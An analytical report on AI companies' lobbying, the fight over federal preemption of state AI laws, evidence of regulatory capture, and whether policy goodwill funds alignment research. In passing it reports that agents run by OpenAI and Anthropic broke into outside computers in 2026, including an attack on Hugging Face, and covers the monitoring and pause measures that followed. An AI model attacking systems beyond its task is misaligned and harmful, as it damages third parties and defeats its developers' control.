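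### Lobbying

Companies' lobbying reports to Congress allow a more regular comparison. Axios (2025) and Quartz (2026) give figures for Anthropic and OpenAI. The table's early 2026 amounts are calculated from the increases Quartz reports.

| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI's business |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $360,000 | $560,000 |
| April to June 2025 | $910,000 | $620,000 |
| January to March 2026 | About $1.56 million | About $1.02 million |
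| April to June 2026 | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |

Anthropic's quarterly lobbying spending rose more than fivefold in a little over a year, and much of the increase came while its relations with the administration were getting worse. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that the company discussed its dispute with the Pentagon, among other subjects, with lawmakers in early 2026. The dispute gave Anthropic an obvious reason to seek support elsewhere in government, and its safety reputation evidently wasn't enough to make lobbyists unnecessary.

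Even so, Anthropic's lobbying spending in its record quarter was only about a third of the $5.8 million that Meta spent in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025). Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six large technology and AI companies in early 2026, or more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet, Google's parent, had 88 of them.

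Nvidia's experience suggests that personal relationships can matter more than lobbying budgets or research. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, a major concession. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the change for months and had cultivated a close relationship with Trump. Nvidia's importance to the American economy must also have helped, but the company did not owe its access to alignment research or to an unusually large lobbying budget. By mid-2026 Anthropic was spending more on lobbying than Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

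### Overriding state AI laws

The most valuable thing the companies asked Washington for was probably preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. A federal statute could cancel the duties that California, New York and Illinois had imposed, even if it put nothing as strict in their place.

Companies' alignment research records again did not predict their positions. Anthropic opposed preemption in 2025. OpenAI and Google, which also have prominent alignment teams, supported it, as did Meta. Google also called for a light federal framework, and lobbyists for Amazon and Microsoft backed a moratorium on state laws. xAI challenged Colorado's AI law in court.

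| Date | Measure | Effect on state AI laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in a budget bill | Would have blocked them | The Senate had removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Tells the Justice Department to challenge them, and withholds some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws | No court had ruled on the challenges |
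| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | Asks for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress had passed no such law |
| July 2026 | Draft FTC policy statement | Treats some as overridden if they conflict with federal rules | The FTC had asked for comments |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a House bill | Bars new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | One of its two authors was rewriting it |

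The 2025 Senate vote was a severe defeat for companies with much larger lobbying budgets than Anthropic's. Anthropic, which was on the winning side, had lobbied on the AI provisions of the same budget bill and more than doubled its spending that quarter. But it may not have contributed much to the result, because 99 senators would not have voted together on account of one small company, and many states wanted to protect laws that had nothing to do with advanced models.

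The administration's pressure may have had some effect even without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. The lawsuits gave Colorado's legislators a good reason to change the law, though they may have had others. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed important requirements on safety and testing.

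The FRONTIER Act, written by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, came closer to a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their June draft, which would have overridden state laws for three years, and quotes a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill they introduced in July covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California uses. It would also give CAISI a basis in law and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). That is ten times the centre's current budget.

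After the elections Trahan published an outline of a very different approach. Federal rules would become a minimum, and states could keep or pass anything more protective. A state could, for example, copy Illinois's yearly audits, which the July text would have prevented, as long as its audits were stricter than the federal ones. Trahan would also expand the reporting of safety incidents, and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

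A federal minimum would not give companies the single national rulebook that most of them wanted. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group that counted the state bills, argued at a panel on 1 December that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for smaller businesses. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports the opposing view of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah. Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he objected to the three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Schruers's point about small businesses is a weak objection to the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, which largely exempt them, though it may be fair for the hundreds of other state bills.

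House Republicans hoped to pass the summer bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Obernolte hadn't agreed to Trahan's changes, and she was considering going ahead without him. A bill generally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, where Democrats will have 56.

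## Evidence for and against regulatory capture

An industry can capture regulation by getting a strict law that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or by persuading legislators to pass no law. Critics accuse AI companies of both, and of drawing attention to speculative dangers so that officials neglect the harm AI already does. Each accusation needs its own evidence, because the same fact can support one and undermine another. For example, if Anthropic asks a state to require audits, that fits the claim that companies use safety rules to shut out competitors, but is hard to reconcile with the claim that they use safety research to avoid rules.

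### Three charges

Both academics and politicians have charged that safety rules shut out competitors. According to a summary in Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI & Society* that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture by powerful incumbents, who can exploit it for economic or political advantage. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists. David Sacks made a similar charge against Anthropic in 2025.

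Safety rules seem easier to misuse than most, because a company can defend a test that its own staff invented more easily than a tax on its rivals, and few legislators could tell whether the test is necessary. This doesn't necessarily mean that a particular law is an example of capture. It wouldn't be if smaller developers were exempt or could comply cheaply, and if new developers kept entering the market after it passed. The safety laws in California, New York and Illinois exempt most small developers, but they are too new for anyone to know whether they discourage new developers from entering. A large company lobbying to remove such an exemption would be better evidence of capture.

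As Tran and colleagues summarise it, *Anti-Regulatory AI* by Yew and Judge (2025) argues that safety claims help companies get voluntary standards instead of binding rules. OpenAI's 2024 letter against SB 1047, which cited the companies' voluntary promises, is a good example.

This charge would be false if voluntary promises led to binding rules, or at least didn't delay them. Legislators in three states turned the safety frameworks that companies had already published into legal duties backed by penalties. At the federal level the charge looks stronger, because Congress has passed no general law on testing since the promises of 2023, and the White House accord of September 2026 was another voluntary agreement. But the Trump administration opposed strict rules and would probably have preferred a voluntary accord even if no company had published safety research.

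The third charge, that attention to future risks displaces attention to present harms, comes mainly from AI ethics researchers and rights groups. An ethics researcher interviewed by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* made the related complaint that an outsized focus on systems that generate text and images let policymakers ignore the use of AI in policing, surveillance and war. In Europe, civil society groups objected when the code of practice made it compulsory to assess loss of control but not discrimination.

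One could test the charge of displacement by comparing legislatures that have acted on catastrophic risks with similar ones that haven't, to see which passed more laws on discrimination or surveillance. Nobody seems to have done this. The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Google and Microsoft asked for a weaker duty on discrimination in the European code without raising fears of runaway AI. American states considered more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, most of which had nothing to do with catastrophes. But a single legislative office has limited hours, as Hall and Deardorff assume in their model, so an aide who works on biological weapons has less time for biased hiring software. Displacement is therefore more plausible within an office than across a whole country.

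People who allege regulatory capture can have interests too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate complaints about capture, including statements by Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups. They also cite research on how talk of capture helped to legitimise taxi deregulation in Boston. A company that wants no rules can easily make the same accusation about any proposed rule.

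### What experts and journalists describe

Much industry influence happens in private, so one way to learn about it is to interview people who work close to it. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups, four of them in Europe. They excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy, asked for additions, and asked which mattered most in AI.

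Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about and how, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private dinners, came up in 13. Academic capture, in which companies influence researchers who then influence officials, came up in 10, and information management, in which companies choose what to reveal, came up in 9. Donations came up in only 4, and threats in none.

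These figures count perceptions, so an interviewee naming agenda-setting doesn't establish that a company changed any law. The list may have prompted some answers, and Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random. The experts might also underestimate some kinds of influence, because a staffer is more likely to notice a lobbyist at a dinner than a test result a company withheld.

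The interviews contain specific complaints about safety work. Some experts worried that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 had in effect set the agenda for regulation. Another said companies selectively share examples of responsible conduct, partly to suggest that officials don't need to intervene. The former congressional staffer thought large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, which would spare them new costs while competitors had to catch up. The interviews took place 20 months before California required safety frameworks, so the staffer was not reacting to that law.

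But few of the experts thought that companies were using regulation to exclude rivals. Only three discussed the effects of AI policy on competition, and two were sceptical. An economist said that barriers to entry didn't matter when a training run cost a billion dollars. A think tank executive said that developers weren't yet trying to protect their markets through regulation because they hadn't commercialised their products. The economist's reason still seems good, since computing power costs a developer far more than compliance does. The executive's reason no longer holds, because Anthropic and OpenAI now have large markets to protect.

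Most of the experts feared that rules would be weak or absent. They described companies warning that regulation would damage innovation or make the United States lose an arms race with China. Some executives claimed that the people who build AI understand it too well to fear it. Companies that make this claim are using their technical status to play down danger, which is almost the opposite of what critics accuse Anthropic of doing.

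Most interviewees also didn't believe that companies had captured US policy. But between them they named 14 different goals for AI regulation, including innovation, community empowerment and legal certainty, and Carpenter's standard is hard to apply when people disagree this much about the public interest. An expert who cares most about innovation and one who cares most about preventing catastrophe could disagree about whether the same weak law resulted from capture.

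In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies", and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The AI Accountability Lab, where the project's leaders work, describes these as cases "fitting capture patterns" and presents them as evidence of a growing threat.

How the researchers chose the articles greatly affected the results. They drew 25 from a collection shared by members of a private discussion forum and the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

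| | Articles from the forum | Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | 25 | 75 |
| Instances of capture mechanisms | 79 | 170 |
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that mention officials moving to or from industry | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with no capture mechanism | 0 | 11 |

Lobbying is more than ten times as common in the forum's articles as in the Reuters ones. The Reuters sample is the better guide to how common lobbying actually is, but it still reflects what reporters consider news. Reporters may write about an official who leaves government for Google, but they don't write about the many officials who stay in their jobs.

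Deciding what counts as an instance was also difficult. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for the other 35. For example, only one of them classified a report about a partnership between the AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the government. They settled such disagreements by discussion, and in this case dropped the coercion label. Discussion is a reasonable way to resolve ambiguity, but a different group might have reached a very different figure from 249.

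Birhane and colleagues state that they don't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Some of the most common mechanisms they identify wouldn't amount to capture under Carpenter's standard. For example, a company that disregards existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, hasn't changed those laws. Birhane and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency. They may be right, but a count of news reports isn't enough to support that conclusion.

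The 249 instances also aren't evidence about safety research, because none of the 27 mechanisms is about it. The nearest is "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of ethics or safety without taking meaningful action. A company that published a serious study of its model's flaws wouldn't meet that definition, even if the study helped it get a favourable rule. The list therefore omits the form of influence that matters most here, in which a company gains from real research.

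The researchers also recorded the arguments that appeared alongside these mechanisms. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 of the 100 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). Claims about national interest and competitiveness were also frequent. Self-regulation appeared only occasionally, and warnings about catastrophic AI aren't among the arguments they describe. Companies that oppose regulation apparently have plenty of arguments that don't depend on safety, which is weak evidence against the idea that the industry influences regulation mainly by talking about safety. However, researchers looking for excuses for weak rules might not have recorded a company's warning as one.

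### The evidence that companies submit

Public comments allow a more direct test of one kind of capture. Before a US agency issues a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal and consider the comments it receives. If companies capture agencies by overwhelming them with technical information, as Wagner theorizes, their comments should contain more of it than comments from others.

In November 2026, Tran and colleagues published a study of 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They started with almost 13,700 comments and removed duplicates and those shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. They then used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited, and checked a sample of its extractions against their own. Because longer comments cite more sources, they controlled for length when comparing commenters.

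| Commenter | Citations, relative to a business comment of equal length | Cited research that was the commenter's own | Share of that research in preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 117 of 748 works (15.6%) | 64.1% |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 7 of 443 (1.6%) | 28.6% |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 27 of 173 (15.6%) | 18.5% |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 179 of 1,302 (13.7%) | 48.6% |
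| Universities | 2.4 | 462 of 1,146 (40.3%) | 38.5% |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. This is good evidence against the claim that companies capture agencies through the volume of evidence in their comments. It is also awkward for companies that call for evidence-based policy. Tran and colleagues suspect such calls are sometimes meant to delay regulation.

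The finding applies better to individual firms than to industry as a whole. Trade associations cited more sources than the firms they represent and were especially likely to cite laws. The difference between trade associations and universities wasn't statistically significant. A company may therefore submit a short comment with a few links and leave the detailed argument to its association. If so, industry as a whole submits more evidence than the row for businesses shows.

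The table's last two columns come from what Tran and colleagues call an exploratory analysis. Businesses cited their own research only 117 times, and 64.1 percent of those citations were to preprints, papers that hadn't yet gone through peer review. Companies may therefore be giving officials findings that no independent expert has checked. But AI researchers routinely post preprints, and many good papers never appear anywhere else. Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses cite their own research most often, but their figures show that universities do this far more often.

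Only 38 commenters, 5 percent of those in the analysis, made 55 percent of all citations to a commenter's own work, including its web pages. Thirteen were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. An official worried about one-sided evidence would do better to look at who wrote a particular comment than to distrust businesses in general.

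The study has several limitations as evidence about AI developers. The business category includes any company that commented, so a bank worried about credit rules counts as much as OpenAI. Some safety research may also be counted under websites, because AI companies publish many of their test results as web pages and reports instead of journal articles. One of the main regressions covers 26 proposals instead of 40. Tran and colleagues also don't know what officials did with the evidence, since many of the proposals never led to a rule.

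A company might also influence officials without citing much. Tran and colleagues point to earlier research that found businesses had a disproportionate effect on US agencies' final rules. Officials may listen to a large employer because it can sue them or because it will have to carry out the rule. Tran and colleagues also describe Love (2026), a study of 854 federal rules. It found that in about two-thirds of the cases where agencies referred to comments, they did not change the binding text. An agency can thus discuss a well-documented comment at length without acting on it.

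Public comments are among the places where information capture is least likely, because anyone can read them and a university can reply. A company has a much greater advantage when it briefs officials on an unreleased model, and counting citations can't detect a result the company never mentioned.

Neither these studies nor Leach's study of Senate hearings follows a company's safety research from publication to a meeting and then to a rule change that left the public worse off. Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 comes closest, but whether the resulting amendments harmed the public is a matter of judgement. The studies therefore give more reason to worry about capture than to conclude that it has happened.

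### The dispute over open-weight models

A 2026 dispute over open-weight models came closer to testing the companies' motives. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own computers, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to models that stay on computers the companies control. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported in July that the two rivals were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, which compete with their own products.

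Amodei's safety argument is about what a developer can do after something goes wrong. If Anthropic finds that a customer is using Claude to plan an attack, it can close the account and improve the safeguards for everyone else. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither, because even if it publishes a safer version, people can keep their copies of the dangerous one. This matters more as models become more capable, because a developer that wrongly judges a model safe to release can't undo the mistake.

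The argument is sound but incomplete. OpenAI could contain its agents after they attacked Hugging Face because it was running them itself. But the same incident showed that keeping a model closed doesn't prevent serious harm. The added danger of releasing another open model also depends on what people can already download, so keeping an American model closed protects hardly anyone if an equally capable one is available from China.

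Critics, including Sacks, say scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release open models of their own. Amodei worries that no single company can decide who uses an open model, while supporters of open models see this as an advantage. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research. Researchers can modify and study an open model more freely than a closed one.

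Open models also make regulators less dependent on companies, as CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models showed. If legislators restricted open models, officials and academics would rely more on the evidence that closed developers chose to provide. A rule that Amodei supported sincerely could therefore still increase the risk of information capture. Legislators who accept his argument would have a strong reason to also give outside researchers a right to study closed models.

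The design of a proposed rule can help show whether a company supports it for safety or for commercial advantage. Suppose testers examine ten open models and find that two could help someone make a biological weapon. A rule banning the release of any model that fails the test would stop only those two, while a rule requiring every developer to be able to withdraw its model after release would stop all ten and place no burden on a closed developer. If the tests are reliable, a company worried only about weapons should be satisfied with the first rule. If it insists on the second, it should explain to legislators why the other eight models are dangerous.

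The rules that companies accept for themselves are also relevant evidence. Axios reports that Anthropic had endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports on the results, with penalties that the state's attorney general could seek in court. OpenAI endorsed a later version without these requirements. Anthropic's willingness to accept demanding rules for its own models makes its warnings somewhat more credible, though a large company can afford frequent tests more easily than a small one. In OpenAI's favour, it has released an open model and could lose something if legislators restricted such models.

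The argument over distillation has less to do with safety. Distillation means training a model on the output of another company's model, which can be a cheap way to get a similar product. OpenAI warned policymakers about it, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft. The harm is mainly commercial. A copy raises a safety concern if it keeps the original's abilities without its safeguards, but the same concern would apply to a dangerous model built without distillation. Advocates of open models fear that rules against distillation could also restrict models that weren't copied. A company that objected to distillation on safety grounds would need to explain why a model's origin makes it more dangerous.

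OpenAI denied that it opposed openness. A spokesperson said the company saw open models as part of "democratizing access" within a national framework, but it hadn't explained how that would work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, although the government had no detailed safety standards for American models yet. Without a specific rule to compare with the companies' requests, there was no basis for a finding of capture. If officials propose one, the most useful evidence will be whether OpenAI and Anthropic support exemptions for open models that pass the same tests as the companies' own models, and whether they would keep supporting the rule if it also delayed their own releases.

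### Remedies

Legislators can guard against capture without first settling the companies' motives. Wei and colleagues recommend more expertise in government and civil society. A regulator with its own researchers and computers can repeat a company's test or run one the company left out. If a company reports only the three tests out of ten on which its model did best, the regulator can run the other seven. The company then has less to gain from selective reporting and may report all ten itself.

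This requires money and rules on access and publication. The US centre has a small budget and must hire people whom AI companies could pay far more. Wei and colleagues suggest better salaries and working conditions to keep officials from leaving for industry, and stricter enforcement of limits on what they may do after they leave. One interviewee thought government ethics offices often don't know enough about AI companies to recognise a conflict of interest. But rules that are too strict could keep out people the government needs, as the removal of Collin Burns from CAISI may have done.

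Some of the expertise in Congress currently comes from industry. Interviewees said companies help pay for technical staff in government offices. One said these staff sometimes make an office less likely to support the most extreme kinds of regulation. That could be because the staff know which rules would work, or because companies help pay them. If Congress paid the same people itself, it would keep their knowledge and rule out the second explanation.

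Independent funding would also make universities, think tanks and auditors less dependent on AI companies. An academic who needs a company's computing power for her next project has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, even if nobody there pressures her. Public grants and shared computers would let her study the same models without that worry. A state could also collect a fee from every large developer and assign the auditors itself. The industry would still pay for audits, but an auditor wouldn't lose a client by writing a damaging report.

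Other funders have interests as well. Foundations fund Birhane and colleagues' laboratory, which makes it independent of AI companies but not of the preferences of donors who fund research on AI's harms. Several funders with different views are probably safer than one supposedly neutral source. *AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli and colleagues, 2025) goes much further and proposes democratic control over technological infrastructure. Public ownership would reduce officials' dependence on private models. But a government that built its own advanced models would be testing its own products, and its officials might be as reluctant as any company to publish bad results.

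Interviewees disagreed about disclosure. One thought that publishing a list of lobbyists' meetings with policymakers would help only slightly. Another cited two US laws, on lobbying and on agents of foreign governments, as transparency rules that work because officials enforce them strictly. A third had been to dinners that stretched the legal limits on gifts as far as possible, which suggests that disclosure rules need to cover social events as well as formal meetings.

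A list of meetings shows who had access but not what they wanted. To judge whether a company changed a rule, outsiders need the company's requests and each draft of the rule, as they had with Anthropic's letter on SB 1047. The European Commission could have provided most of this for the code of practice by publishing the minutes of its workshops with model providers. Companies would want to remove details of unreleased models or security flaws, and officials could allow that while still publishing the changes each company requested.

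The timing of consultation matters too. One European interviewee thought the stage before anyone drafts a law might be the most important, because the first draft fixes how people think about the problem. Holding the civil society workshop on the European code before the first draft, instead of after the third, would have taken little extra effort. Wei and colleagues warn that wider consultation can slow policymaking, which is a real drawback when models change every few months, but an agency can consult companies and their critics at the same time.

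Birhane and colleagues recommend applying lessons from tobacco control, including binding rules on how officials and companies interact. A health ministry can write a good law on cigarettes without tobacco companies' help, so it loses little by limiting contact with them. An AI regulator that did the same would lose access to unreleased models. It could instead assign some staff to work with a company's researchers on tests and others to negotiate with the company over rules. CAISI's current instructions come closer to combining these roles.

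## Whether goodwill pays for alignment research

Companies' influence over policy might be worth its risks if it leads them to fund alignment research that they would otherwise skip. An AI company that expects officials to reward a project has one more reason to fund it. But officials can reward only what they notice, so the company could also move money and staff away from research that officials are less likely to see.

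### How goodwill could enter a research budget

Suppose a company is considering two projects (the figures here are invented). One is a test for a dangerous capability, such as helping with a cyberattack. It is worth 4 to the company, plus 3 in goodwill because officials can see and understand it. The other is long-term research on how people could oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. It is worth 5 to the company but earns no goodwill, because officials can't see it.

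If each project costs 6, the company would fund neither without goodwill. Goodwill raises the value of the test to 7, so the company funds the test but not the long-term research. The public gets a test it would not otherwise have had.

If each project costs 3 and the company has only one team to do them, goodwill instead changes which project it chooses. Without goodwill, the company would choose the long-term research, which brings a net gain of 2, over the test, which brings 1. Goodwill raises the test's net gain to 4, so the team moves to the test. If the company has two teams, it does both projects with or without goodwill, so goodwill only adds to its gain.

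The example includes only the projects' value to the company. A test might prevent an attack next month, while the long-term research might produce nothing useful, so moving the team isn't necessarily bad for the public. It does harm only if the lost research would have been worth more to the public than the test, and officials who can't see that research would struggle to judge this.

A company can also earn goodwill without doing research. In autumn 2026, Anthropic said it would put 5 percent of its shares into a fund for the public good, which could help workers who lose out to AI, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new 'public good' fund*. The shares would be worth about $48 billion at the $965 billion valuation from an earlier funding round. If officials worry more about jobs than about alignment, a company may earn more goodwill by spending on jobs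 than on alignment research.

Anthropic has described reasoning that resembles the first case. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it said it had hoped that evidence from capability tests would help persuade governments and other companies to require safeguards. It also supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risks after quick tests no longer gave clear results. Influence over policy was therefore one benefit Anthropic expected from testing. But it wanted rules that would bind its competitors, which is different from wanting goodwill from officials, and it needed the test results anyway to apply its own policy.

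### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

On 5 July 2023, seven weeks after Sam Altman first testified to the Senate, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would research how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was dedicating 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to this problem over the next four years.

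This was long-term research of the kind that earns no goodwill in the example. But officials could read the pledge, so OpenAI could gain goodwill by announcing the research, whether or not it later supplied the computing power.

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said that the team never came close to receiving the promised 20 percent, and that OpenAI's leaders still repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to him, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

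The pledge was vague enough that OpenAI could dispute whether it had broken it. The company had promised alignment research 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which could mean equal amounts each year for four years or almost nothing until the fourth year. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team which it meant. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so it might have counted alignment work done elsewhere in the company.

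A company could keep such a promise and still give alignment a shrinking share of its resources. If OpenAI's computing use grew to 500 units a year, 5 units for alignment would be only 1 percent of the total.

After the team's leaders left, Altman and Greg Brockman described an approach that, according to Kahn, emphasized testing models under development much more than theories about controlling future ones. This resembles the case in which the team moves from long-term research to the test, but goodwill isn't the obvious cause, since testing current models also helps a company sell them. Leike blamed the company's interest in "shiny products". Several of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and lost his influence, although one said it had existed from the start.

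The team did produce some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. OpenAI might have done this research without a public pledge, since it already had an alignment team whose members joined the new one.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost access to officials when it closed its best-known alignment team. Three months later it signed its first testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute. If a company can close such a team and still gain access, fear of losing access gives it little reason to keep one. Officials may have reasoned that OpenAI still employed other safety researchers, or they may just have wanted to see its models.

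OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving while the company merged safety and research under a new vice president. The merger could give safety researchers more influence over how OpenAI trains its models, or it could make them easier to move to other work. Comparing how many people and chips were assigned to alignment before and after the merger would help show which happened.

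### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the company a reason other than goodwill to pay for safety research. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. A company that takes this promise seriously must pay for safeguards before it releases its next model, regardless of what officials think.

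Anthropic reports that the promise worked this way. To meet its own standard, it developed classifiers, which screen users' requests and a model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It put the stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025. This is the company's own assessment, but it is plausible because the safeguards took considerable effort and the policy clearly defined when Anthropic needed them.

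The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed the pledge to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, which meant that the company could no longer show the risk was low, but this didn't show that the risk was high either.
- The political climate had turned against regulation. Governments were giving priority to competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little traction at the federal level.
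- Some of the stricter requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund write that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because a declaration could lead to very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A test that might stop a release therefore costs the company much more than the researchers' time. A strict promise can discourage a company from finding out whether it needs safeguards, even if it also encourages the company to develop them.

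The political reason is the most relevant to goodwill. If officials care less about safety, a company gains less goodwill from restraint, so it would probably promise less. But Anthropic's explanation was that if it stopped while its competitors continued, less careful developers would take the lead. That argument would apply even if every official admired Anthropic for stopping.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic probably didn't prompt the change, although Pete Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum on the day it published the new policy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* dates one of the goals accompanying the policy to 19 February, so the company had written at least part of the new system before the ultimatum.

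Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge was weaker than many people believed. A footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The company also kept its existing safeguards in 2026. Williams and Freund came to see the revision more favourably because they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still worried that other developers would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

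One proposal is for Anthropic to promise minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. Outsiders could check such a promise more easily than a promise to keep risk acceptable. It would need a clearer definition than OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge, and whoever checked it would need access to the accounts.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with regular risk reports and a "roadmap" of public goals that it does not treat as binding. In April, Anthropic (2026) reported in its log of policy changes that it had met two of these goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is a modest achievement, and the company replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

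Anthropic's third, more demanding goal was an automated way to find jailbreaks (methods of getting around a model's safeguards) that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Its target date was 1 January 2027, and it reported meeting the goal on 6 October 2026. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself, but the early completion is decent evidence that it kept funding the work without a binding promise to do so.

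### Promises after the incidents of 2026

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models gave both companies reasons to spend on safety that had little to do with goodwill. A company whose agents attack strangers' computers risks lawsuits and losing customers, even if officials don't reward it for preventing another attack.

OpenAI announced its changes on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which described a two-week pause in some of its training and a new system for monitoring models while they train and take tests. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. This figure isn't comparable to the 20 percent it promised in 2023, which had a different base. The company also said that it was continuing to "invest aggressively in alignment research", but it gave no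 amount, so almost any level of spending would satisfy this promise.

Press accounts made one of the measures sound stricter than it was. Fortune (2026) described an automatic pause if staff could not resolve an alert within 30 minutes. According to OpenAI, the staff who receive the alert are expected to pause the activity themselves.

By November OpenAI had kept some of its promises, at least by its own account. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company now monitored all internal deployments in which models used tools, and that it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage. The most convincing evidence is that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers can see that the model isn't on sale and the delay presumably costs the company money. But OpenAI could have held back the model without funding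 alignment research.

OpenAI has only partly kept Altman's September pledge to host outside evaluators with the same access as employees. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models. The blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that they fell short of the pledge. He seems to be right, since OpenAI offered the evaluators only "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use.

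Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

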